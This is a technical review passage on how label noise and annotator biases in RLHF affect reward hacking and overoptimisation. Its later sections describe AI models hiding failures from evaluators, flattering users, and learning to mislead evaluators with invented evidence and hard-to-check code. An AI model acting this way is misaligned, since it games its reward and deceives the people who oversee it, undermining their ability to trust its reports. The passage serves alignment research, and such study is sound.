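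How the five scores were combined also mattered. A simple average avoided overoptimisation in best-of-N when the labels were clean but not when they were noisy. All five models learned from the same data, including the same wrong labels, and differed only in the starting weights of their output layers and the order of their training examples. Averaging can cancel errors peculiar to one model, but not errors that all five learned from the same wrong labels.

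Two rules that treated the scores more cautiously worked with either kind of label. One used the lowest of the five scores, and the other subtracted a penalty when the models disagreed. With noisy labels, the models disagreed much more from the start of PPO training. Their disagreement grew to about 2.5 times its starting level when the policy maximised their average score, but by only about 20% when the penalty was included. Noise thus made the scores less reliable, but it also increased the disagreement, which the optimiser could use as a warning sign.

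PPO also needed a small KL penalty. In the noisy condition, a weight of τ = 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimisation with either cautious rule. A single reward model needed τ = 0.2, and the policy then earned noticeably less gold reward.

Khalaf and colleagues made a more direct comparison using the answers, gold model and training code from this study. They fitted reward models to datasets of 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 and 80,000 comparisons, with either none or 25% of the labels wrong, and repeated each training run with four random seeds. They then applied best-of-N and two related selection rules to 800 prompts, with 12,600 answers for each.

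Hacking sometimes appeared with clean labels but was more pronounced with noisy ones, and more apparent when the reward model had less data. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that the errors of a reward model trained on few examples vary more sharply from one answer to another, so a few draws may bring a deceptive early gain. The two studies share so much material that their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experiments.

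The curves did not always rise and then fall. In some runs, the learned reward conflicted with the gold reward from the start, and every increase in N lowered the gold reward. In others, the gold reward fell or stayed flat, then rose at large N. Someone who stopped sampling at the first decline would have missed that recovery.

Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem implying that under best-of-N, the expected true reward has at most one turning point as N grows, but the theorem's stated conditions are not sufficient. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 40th and 60th percentiles of learned reward and between the 99.85th and 99.95th, and 0 everywhere else. The expected true reward then falls from 0.20 at N = 1 to 0.03 at N = 30, rises to 0.38 at N = 1,000 and falls to 0.01 at N = 10,000. The conclusion, which would make the best N easy to find, does hold if the true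 reward rises and then falls at most once as the learned reward increases. Noisy labels need not produce that relationship, so the safest way to choose N is to check the true reward, or the best available stand-in, at many values of N.

### Noise as missing information

Part of the harm may come simply from having less information. If either response is equally likely to be the better one, a clean label carries one bit. A label that is wrong with probability ε carries

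1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits

| Labels reversed | Information per label | Clean labels with the same total information as 46,000 noisy ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 bits | 32,800 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 24,400 |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 8,700 |
| 35% | 0.07 bits | 3,000 |

This is only a rough guide, because reward models don't use information perfectly, but it helps explain why the results from Atari and from language models look so different. The contractors' 5–10% error rate left more than half of the information intact, while reversing a quarter of the labels removed about four-fifths of it. Coste and colleagues also reversed 35% of the labels, and cautious ensembles still reduced overoptimisation.

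The lost-information explanation also fits Khalaf and colleagues' finding that small datasets and noisy labels both make hacking more visible. If lost information were the only problem, teams could choose between clean and noisy labels on cost alone. At 25% noise, noisy labels would be better value only if they cost less than about a fifth as much as clean ones.

A wrong label can do more harm than a missing one because it raises the score of the worse response. Where comparisons are sparse, there may be no other label to correct it.

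### Random reversals and human mistakes

Randomly reversing 25% of a dataset's labels poorly imitates annotators who disagree 25% of the time. In an extreme case, half of all pairs might be exact ties, and people might never make a mistake on the other half. If someone arbitrarily names a winner for each tie, people's choices will contradict the official labels on half of the ties, or 25% of all pairs. None of these contradictions would push the optimiser towards a worse response, because tied responses are equally good. Random reversal at the same rate would also reverse the labels on a quarter of the clear cases, including those where one answer is harmful.

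These experiments therefore probably overstate the damage from human noise that occurs mainly in close comparisons. They also can't test the argument that such noise is useful, because random reversals are equally likely at every reward gap and so carry no information about how strong a preference is.

Random reversals may also understate the damage from other human mistakes, because the reversals are spread evenly over the dataset, while real annotators may repeatedly miss the same kind of fault.

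The measure of success is also artificial, because both language-model studies followed Gao and colleagues in using a gold model. A "clean" label in these studies is one that agrees exactly with the gold model, which is itself a neural network. If a policy exploits a weakness in that model, the experiment records an improvement. Ibarz and colleagues used human labellers, but they judged the agents by game score, which was not always what the labellers were trying to reward.

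### What gains from denoising imply

Several methods try to remove or discount wrong labels. If this improves policies, it would count against the claim that noise in general makes rewards harder to game, because that claim implies that removing noise should make policies worse.

Ibarz and colleagues built a simple version into their reward model. They assumed that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability of a choice from P to

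0.9P + 0.05

The model then treats a surprising label as a probable mistake. Suppose the learned reward favours one clip by 6 and a new label favours the other. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would push the reward strongly towards the new label, while the adjusted formula pushes with only about 4% of that force. Ibarz and colleagues used the adjusted formula throughout, so their finding that 5–10% noise did little harm in most games applies to a method that already allows for mistaken labels.

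Two methods from 2024, R3M and RIME, go further by judging labels individually. R3M gives every comparison its own adjustment, which can account for a label that the reward contradicts, and penalises these adjustments to keep them sparse. RIME compares each label with the current reward model's prediction, keeps labels that look plausible and reverses those that look extremely unlikely. Both methods are designed for corrupted labels, and their developers report more robust learning when some labels are wrong. Such gains are evidence that wrong labels do harm, because a method that ignores or reverses useful information should perform worse.

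Experiments that reverse labels at random are weaker evidence about noise that varies with the size of the preference. When a method recovers the original labels, the improvement comes from removing errors that carried no information. It doesn't show that removing hesitation or close disagreements would help.

A filter can also remove too much. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer A to B and the other 40 sincerely prefer B. A filter that treats the minority as mistaken would turn this split into unanimous support for A, and the best-fitting reward gap would rise from 0.41 to infinity.

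Modelling the slips avoids this if the assumed rate is right. Under the formula that Ibarz and colleagues used, an observed 60–40 split corresponds to a true split of 61–39, so the reward gap rises only from 0.41 to 0.45. For a 90–10 split, it rises from 2.2 to 2.8. But when more than 95% of people agree, the formula puts no finite limit on the gap. Correcting for noise therefore weakens the protection that conflicting labels give against extreme rewards. Because the correction widens reward gaps, a fair test of denoising has to compare policies at the same KL divergence.

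An engineer can estimate how often annotators slip from pairs with an obvious answer. If annotators get 5% of those wrong, slips alone can't explain why 40% of them choose the less popular response in another pair. Most of those minority labels must reflect a close call, a difference in taste or a shared difficulty in judging the answers, so a filter that deletes them would discard more than noise.

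## Reward errors that improve training

Wrong labels usually make a learned reward worse to optimise against, but a less accurate reward model sometimes trains a better policy. Some errors in human data might be worth keeping if this happened reliably. The best explanation is that some less accurate rewards help a policy learn faster, but these rewards can still be easy to game.

### The accuracy paradox

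In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a dataset of long answers to ambiguous factual questions to train reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied the reward models' accuracy by training them for different numbers of steps. Test accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then trained small language models against these rewards with PPO and scored the results with separate reward models. On all three tasks, the highest-scoring language model was trained with a moderately accurate reward model, not the most accurate one.

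This is weak evidence. The judging models were right only 70% to 78% of the time, hardly better than the best reward models they judged. Chen and colleagues also picked the top run from many. If accuracy made no difference, the most accurate of ten reward models would come first only one time in ten. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate models led to overfitting, but they didn't test this explanation.

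The study also can't show whether moderate accuracy protects against gaming, because policy training stopped whenever the policy moved too far from its reference in KL divergence. The reward models' accuracy varied with how long they were trained, not with the quality of the labels, so the results aren't direct evidence about human error.

### Why a flat reward slows training

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO draw outputs from the policy, score them, and make the ones with above-average scores more likely. In the simplest case, each output y has its own adjustable number θ(y), called a logit, and its probability π(y) is proportional to e^θ(y). Training then changes the logit at the rate

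π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where r(y) is the output's learned reward and V is the policy's current average. An output gains quickly if it scores well above average and already appears often.

Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often. A reward of 0.51 for the better one and 0.49 for the other ranks them correctly, but each score is only 0.01 from the average. Scores of 1 and 0 give the same ranking and move the logits 50 times as fast.

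Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by the reward variance, the average of (r(y) − V)² over the policy's outputs to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount, including the true reward, is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The formula doesn't include accuracy. In a simplified setting, they also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a reward that ranks every output correctly, but fast with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The fast reward scores one good output far above everything else and ranks the rest badly.

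### Faster than the gold reward

Razin and colleagues tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on gold labels, each with a different mix of comparisons from the policy's own outputs and from UltraFeedback. A sixth, artificial reward kept the gold ranking but shrank the scores for half the prompts by a factor of 1,000. The table shows three of the five trained models.

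| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

They rescaled every reward to the same overall spread, so a variance of 0.256 means that about a quarter of the gold reward's variation comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which can't help the policy choose an answer.

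The shrunken reward raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. Early in training, a learned reward worked better than the gold reward. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. However, these correlations come from six rewards, one of which was built to be accurate but to train the policy slowly. With smaller policies or a different gold model, the correlation with variance fell to between 0.26 and 0.41.

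The shrunken reward is also unusual, because rescaling its scores separately for each prompt would nearly restore the gold reward. The experiment shows that accuracy isn't enough, but it doesn't show that accurate reward models are usually flat.

The learned rewards' early lead didn't last. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner than when the policy trained directly on the gold reward, and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. Razin and colleagues thus measured both speed and, over three passes through the prompts, the beginnings of gaming. The less accurate rewards raised the gold score faster at first, but accurate rewards typically reached a given gold score at a lower KL divergence, which is the fairer comparison.

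### One error that helps and one that traps

Training can be slow even when the reward has plenty of variance. Suppose a policy gives the best output 5% of the time, a middling one 50% and a bad one 45%, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. The average true reward starts at −0.4. The table compares training under three learned rewards that differ only in the score they give the middling output. The calculation uses exact gradients, a learning rate of 0.01 and no KL penalty.

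| Score of the middling output | True reward after 200 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 3,000 steps | Steps until the best output reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (too low) | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | about 1,300 |
| 0 (correct) | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | about 2,900 |
| 0.8 (too high) | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | more than 50,000 |

When the middling output scores 0.8, it is above average and ten times as common as the best output, so its logit at first rises eight times as fast as the best output's. As the middling output becomes more probable, the average score rises towards 0.8. The best output's probability drops from 5% to about 1%, and its lead over the average shrinks to 0.2. Both factors in its update are now small, so the policy barely moves. If the middling output scores −1 instead, only the best output is above average, and the policy moves straight towards it.

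Choosing a reward by standard measures of quality would give the wrong one here. The reward that traps the policy ranks all three outputs correctly and has a smaller error than the helpful one, 0.8 against 1. It also starts with the highest reward variance, 0.82, against 0.34 for the correct reward and 0.19 for the helpful one. Its variance collapses only later, as the policy settles on the middling output. Someone who stopped training after 200 steps would also pick that reward, because replacing bad outputs with middling ones is the quickest early gain.

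The error helps only with this kind of training. If the system instead draws ten outputs from the starting policy and keeps the highest-scoring one, the correct reward gives an average true reward of 0.40. Scoring the middling output at −1 lowers this to 0.12, because middling and bad outputs then get the same score, and the system has no basis for choosing the middling one when the best output isn't among the ten.

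### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

The example adapts one from Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), who in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* sort reward errors by their effect on policy-gradient training. In their version, the middling output really is worth 0.8, so the true reward draws the policy toward it and delays progress to the best output. Scoring the middling output at −1 therefore works better than using the true reward. They prove that the delay grows without limit as the best output becomes rarer in the starting policy.

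Reward errors can harm training in two ways. If a bad output scores higher than the best one, the policy may end up producing it, which is ordinary reward hacking. If a common bad output gets a middling score, the policy can stall on it even though the best output still ranks first.

Other errors make little difference. An output that scores below the policy's starting average generally won't gain probability, so it hardly matters how far below it scores. Shang and colleagues also class errors on very rare outputs as harmless. This seems to contradict the earlier three-answer example, where the rare answer C ruined the policy, but their guarantee covers a fixed training time, and the rarity it requires grows exponentially with that time. In the setting of the last table, guaranteeing that an error shifts the policy by at most one percentage point can require the mis-scored output to start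 with a probability below one in 2.2 million for 100 training steps, and below one in 49 billion for 200. More common outputs may still do no harm, but the proof doesn't cover them, and an error that is harmless in a short run can be exploited in a longer one.

The helpful errors, too, help only under some conditions. The proof treats outputs as unrelated, but a language model's outputs share parameters. If the middling and best outputs are similar, making the middling one more likely can also make the best one more likely. Shang and colleagues show that when the two are extremely similar, the policy may need the middling output's score to reach the best output at all.

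They found a related problem in a test that used automatic checks instead of human labels. A language model with 1.7 billion parameters had to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When each constraint earned half the reward and one was much easier, the model could end up learning only the easy one. When only fully correct answers earned a reward, the model could learn both, but in roughly half the runs it learned neither because it rarely produced a fully correct answer to learn from. Both reward schemes tended to work when the two constraints were about equally easy at the start.

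### The same reward with different policies

Shang and colleagues also trained four language models against 13 existing reward models, using another reward model as the gold reward. For three of the 13, the table shows their accuracy on the training prompts and the change in gold reward after two passes through the prompts.

| Language model | RM-Gemma-2B (77.8% accurate) | InternLM2 1.8B (82.8%) | OffsetBias 8B (86.4%) |
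|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.40 | −1.95 | 0.38 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 2.01 | −0.97 | 2.19 |

The least accurate of the 13 reward models, RM-Gemma-2B, did better than the most accurate, OffsetBias, on three of the four language models. The InternLM2 reward model was the best for OLMo, but the smaller Llama model trained with it won only 0.9% of comparisons against its untrained version, as judged by GPT-4. InternLM2's accuracy score was the same in both cases, so it could not have been used to predict this difference.

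Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy score by ignoring wrong rankings in which the worse output still scored below the policy's average. The new score usually predicted the results better, but its correlation with the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Their proofs concern only speed. These experiments measure the final score after a short run, which slow learning and gaming both lower. Slow learning can't push the score below its starting point, so the two negative results for InternLM2 suggest gaming. But two passes are too few to show which of the other rewards would keep working under long optimisation.

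### Whether human errors fall in the right places

None of the three studies varied the noise in human labels. Razin's and Shang's teams took their labels from a gold model and deliberately constructed the helpful errors in their theory. Human data would bring the same benefit only if annotators undervalued common, mediocre outputs while still recognising the rare excellent ones.

Random errors can slow training on average because they aren't chosen to help it. In the three-output example, suppose an error is equally likely to lower the middling output's score to −1 or raise it to 0.8. Half the policies then reach the best output in about 1,300 steps and the other half need more than 50,000, so the average is over 25,000 steps, compared with 2,900 for the correct score.

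Independent random errors raise reward variance but, like the lucky errors that best-of-N selects, add no true reward on average. When the scores are rescaled to a standard spread, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments, these errors slow the policy's early progress.

Even a well-placed error doesn't protect against gaming. In the three-output example, all three rewards score the best output highest, so with unlimited training all three policies end up producing it. Undervaluing the middling output also wouldn't lower an inflated score like answer C's, which the policy could still exploit with enough training.

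## Consistent human errors and their exploitation

Unlike random mistakes, consistent ones don't average out as the data grow, so they enter the learned reward and become part of the goal the model is trained toward. A mistake is consistent when something about the output predicts it. An answer's tone, for example, may well predict that annotators will overrate it, whereas misclicks are unrelated to anything in the answer.

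### A premium on confident wording

Suppose an answer is either correct or wrong, and its wording is either confident or hedged. A correct answer is worth 1 more than a wrong one, and confidence is worth nothing. Annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, but they choose as if confidence were worth 1.5. They also misclick on 10% of comparisons. Half of the pairs they label differ only in correctness, and the other half only in confidence. The table shows the fitted values with their standard errors.

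| Labels for each kind of pair | Fitted value of correctness (truly 1) | Fitted value of confidence (truly 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 1.12 ± 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 1.12 ± 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.776 ± 0.002 | 1.120 ± 0.002 |

The misclicks shrink both values by roughly a quarter, which hardly changes their ratio. The scatter disappears as labels accumulate, but the extra reward for confidence remains.

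A model might answer a hard question with a hedged correct answer 60% of the time and a confident wrong one 40% of the time. The learned reward scores the wrong answer 0.34 higher. Best-of-10 therefore returns the wrong answer whenever it appears in the ten samples, which happens 99.4% of the time. Under a KL penalty with τ = 0.1, the wrong answer's share rises from 40% to 95%.

More labels make this outcome more certain. With 100 labels of each kind, sampling luck puts correctness ahead of confidence about 14% of the time, compared with 7% if there were no misclicks. With 10,000 of each, this practically never happens. Random error gives a little protection by hiding the bias, but it hides real preferences just as well, and the protection fades as the dataset grows.

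The disagreement penalty that Coste and colleagues used does little to reveal this bias, because every reward model in the ensemble learns it. Xing's log-odds test would also miss the bias, just as it misses a consistent preference for a familiar format.

*compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare language models. It lists preferences for length, formatting and agreement among the likely biases in such comparison data. According to the paper, many of these biases come from ordinary habits of human judgement rather than annotation errors, so they will probably be hard to eliminate during collection.

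### When agreement earns reward

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's view even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation increases it. If the starting policy agrees with a false claim with probability p, training with KL weight τ changes that probability by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/τ) over agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average over correcting responses, and Z is the average over all responses. Agreement rises exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. Shapira and colleagues add that if a policy almost never agrees, there is little agreement to amplify. That is true of mild optimisation, but in the earlier three-answer example, an answer that started at 1% of the output rose to over half because its score was so high.

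When optimisation is weak, agreement rises if agreeing responses have the higher average learned reward. With unlimited labels that fit the Bradley-Terry model, this happens exactly when the average log-odds of agreement beating correction are positive. Agreeing responses can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth loses 99% of the time. The average log-odds are −0.09, so very weak optimisation slightly reduces agreement. With stronger optimisation, at τ = 1, the responses that usually win gain enough weight to raise agreement from 50% to 57%. A trial run with weak optimisation could therefore miss a bias that appears under stronger training.

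The team tested existing reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence that selection exploits the bias in the reward, and that correcting responses score higher on most prompts. It doesn't show that annotators caused the bias, because the team tested only finished reward models. They suspect the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, but did not test this.

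One proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward for responses that agree with false claims, just large enough to stop agreement rising above its starting level. In the confident-answer example, the equivalent penalty is 0.34, which would hold wrong answers at 40%, no better than before training. The method also needs a program that detects agreement with false claims, and the policy may learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

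### Length, lists and jargon

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured several stylistic preferences separately by rewriting answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall. For jargon and vagueness, reward models conflicted more than half the time.

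The researchers also examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer had a list, the recorded choice favoured it 65.5% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time. An increase this large can occur without a fault in training. If lists were the only difference between answers, a 65.5% preference would correspond to a reward gap of 0.64. Best-of-N picks the higher score however small the gap, so optimisation can turn a mild human preference into a consistent one.

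Annotators' tastes don't explain everything, however. Across the rewritten pairs, the five features correlated weakly and negatively with human choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with a reward model's choices (0.36). One likely reason is causal confusion, as in T-REX's reward for Pong. If better answers in the training data tended to be longer or more technical, the model could have learned to reward length or technical language itself. Careful, unbiased annotators could produce such data.

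Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses. The method requires knowing which features to exaggerate. The measurements also compare fixed answers, so they don't show how far a policy would exploit the remaining preferences.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Annotators can also be consistently wrong because they can't see everything. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues model an evaluator who sees an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o) about the sequence of events s behind it. The evaluator then makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on the expected return under this belief. Standard reward learning ignores the belief. If each sequence s always produces the same observation o, unlimited comparisons lead it to assign s the value

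G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′), with the sum over all sequences s′

where G is the true return.

Suppose a software assistant tries to install a program and fails. A failure with a visible error message is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −6, and not trying is worth 0. An evaluator who sees a clean log thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, and so values the log at −0.6. The learned reward is therefore 4.4 higher for hiding the failure than for showing it, although hiding it is worse by 1. Hiding would earn the lower reward only if the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

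Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If the evaluator takes a quiet log to mean that the assistant did nothing, the assistant can gain by filling the log with detail that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. Their term for gaining reward by making evaluators overestimate the results is deceptive inflation. They prove that if a policy is optimal under the learned reward but not the true reward, it must show at least one of these faults relative to a policy that is optimal under the true reward but not the learned one.

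Even a belief that is accurate when the evaluator gives their labels can cause this failure. The 10% figure may be right for the policy that produced the comparisons, but training on the labels then makes hidden failures more common. The discrepancy disappears if the evaluator knows exactly which policy they are judging and reasons perfectly, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

An analyst who knows the evaluator's belief can sometimes recover the true returns from the evaluator's comparisons. Two return functions lead to the same choices if their difference has the same average under that belief after every possible observation. The comparisons therefore determine the returns, up to an added constant, exactly when only constant differences meet this condition. Suppose a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, and the evaluator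 considers the two cases equally likely. The analyst can then infer only the average of the two returns. If that average is 5, the returns could be 6 without suppression and 4 with it, or 0 and 10, which would reward suppression.

Lang and colleagues prove that, when the comparisons determine the returns, small errors in the model of the evaluator's belief cause only small errors in the inferred returns. They optimised policies for a simulated evaluator in four small tests. Ignoring the evaluator's belief never produced the best policy, while modelling it did in three tests, though one of these successes was luck because the comparisons did not settle which policy was best. Applying the method to people would require knowing what each evaluator believes, which can vary from person to person.

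### Training on approval

In an early study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers optimised policies to different degrees against a reward fitted to human comparisons, then asked labellers to judge the summaries. As optimisation increased, the labellers' ratings rose at first, then fell, and eventually a higher learned reward went with summaries they liked less. These labellers could at least see that the summaries had got worse.

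In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for faults that evaluators would miss. In one task, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The researchers used two reward models, a general one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one fitted to human judgements of such arguments. In the other task, they rewarded a model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

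After PPO training, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
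| Questions, specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but the trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators put in at least as much effort, spending an average of 558 seconds on a program from the trained model and 540 on one from the untrained model. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

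In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the question-answering experiment. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could not tell which answers were right. The code also cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, the policy lacked the information to answer 86–88% of the questions. When they reran the original training, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

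They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and reward hacking disappeared. When they withheld the full passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the learned reward rose. The original result therefore depended partly on the older set-up. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain with the specific reward. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the prompts, but they didn't rerun the training.

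Wen's team replied that they set the limits deliberately, to imitate people who can't check everything. Their human study still shows that evaluators who had the passage accepted more wrong answers after training. But the experiment supports only the claim that a policy may learn to persuade when neither it nor its reward model has the information that makes an answer right, which is narrower than the paper's title. This is an extreme form of the problem that Lang and colleagues describe. In the one setting where Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, providing that information greatly improved accuracy.

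### Random and predictable errors at equal accuracy

Weak-to-strong training, in which a more capable model learns from a weaker model's labels, allows a cleaner comparison of the two kinds of error. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues kept label accuracy fixed and changed only which labels were wrong. They trained simple classifiers on the internal features of a larger language model.

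When the labels came from a supervisor that used some of the same features, students copied its mistakes and barely surpassed it. They became substantially more accurate than their labels when the errors were random flips instead. When the team added random flips to the supervisor's labels, students recovered roughly the supervisor's own accuracy, so they filtered out the flips but still copied its mistakes, just as the reward model in the two-feature example keeps the extra reward for confidence.

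Models learn errors quickly when the errors follow a simple rule. When the team fine-tuned language models on labels that were wrong for the longest prompts, the models learned this mistake much faster than they learned a weak model's mistakes. In an extreme test, the team added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt so that student models could easily copy it. The students then closed about 0.2% of the gap between the supervisor and a model trained on correct labels, compared with around 20% normally. All these results measure accuracy on labelled examples, not what happens when a policy optimises against the student.

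More capable students might copy fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, or more. In the main experiments, the strongest students copied fewer than smaller students did. But Burns and colleagues expect superhuman models to be very good at imitating people, which could remove this advantage.

Later theory points to similar limits. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its framework, training on biased weak labels doesn't converge to the right answer. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends against excessive training, because the student model overfits to the weak labels. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study a teacher that relies on misleading cues, such as pasture in photographs of cows. If the share of unusual cases differs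 between the teacher's data and the student's, the student can fail to surpass the teacher even with unlimited labels.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show why accuracy is a poor guide to the harm that wrong labels do. They analyse student models whose predictions are linear in their training labels, and measure performance by squared error. Such a student inherits the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. By analogy, a reward model with plenty of data filters out misclicks because no feature of an answer represents them. It inherits raters' preference for confident wording because the language model it is built from represents such wording easily.

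### Labels written by an AI

Shapira and colleagues say their analysis supports feedback based on explicit rules or AI supervision, which could avoid inheriting annotators' preference for agreement. But Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial language models preferred the flattering version of an answer about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. The models also favoured vague answers more than people did.

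The flattery test used only 100 pairs, and GPT-4o, one of the three judges, also generated the answers. Newer models may behave differently. But if these rates were choice probabilities for answers of equal quality, they would correspond to a reward gap of 1.1 to 1.7 in favour of flattery, compared with about 0 for the human labels. The AI judges' consistency would then make the error worse, because fewer random mistakes would obscure it.

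These comparisons of fixed answers can't settle which labels make a reward harder to game. In a test that optimised policies against both kinds of reward, the result would depend as much on the judges as on the labels. Rushed judges may share the annotators' weakness for confident wording and would then credit the policy trained on the human-labelled reward for exploiting it. A fair test needs judges with enough time and information to check the answers.

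### Mixing annotators with different biases

Mixing annotators helps when their biases point in opposite directions. In the two-feature example, suppose half the annotators overrate confidence by 1.5 and the other half underrate it by 0.5. Without misclicks, the pooled labels imply a weight of 0.40 on confidence, which is less than the weight of 1 on correctness, so the hedged correct answer ranks first. If the second group instead overrates confidence by 1.0, the pooled weight on confidence is 1.23, and the confident wrong answer still ranks first.

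The groups' disagreement shows that they have different biases, but not how biased the pool is. Li and Cai prove more generally that disagreement never reveals the error supervisors share, because if the true target shifts by some amount and every supervisor's error shifts by the opposite amount, all the labels stay the same. In one of their examples, two possible targets are consistent with the same labels, but the best weight for the first supervisor is 5/8 for one target and 3/8 for the other.

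A limited number of verified labels can resolve this. Li and Cai show that the number needed to choose the weights depends on the unresolved differences between supervisors, not on the size of the student's representation. Their supervisors are mathematical functions and their students don't train policies, so applying the result to human annotators is an analogy. For the confidence example, the analogy suggests having experts check some answers with full information and no time limit. If the whole pool of annotators gives confident answers extra credit, those labels could reveal it, whereas more ordinary labels never would.
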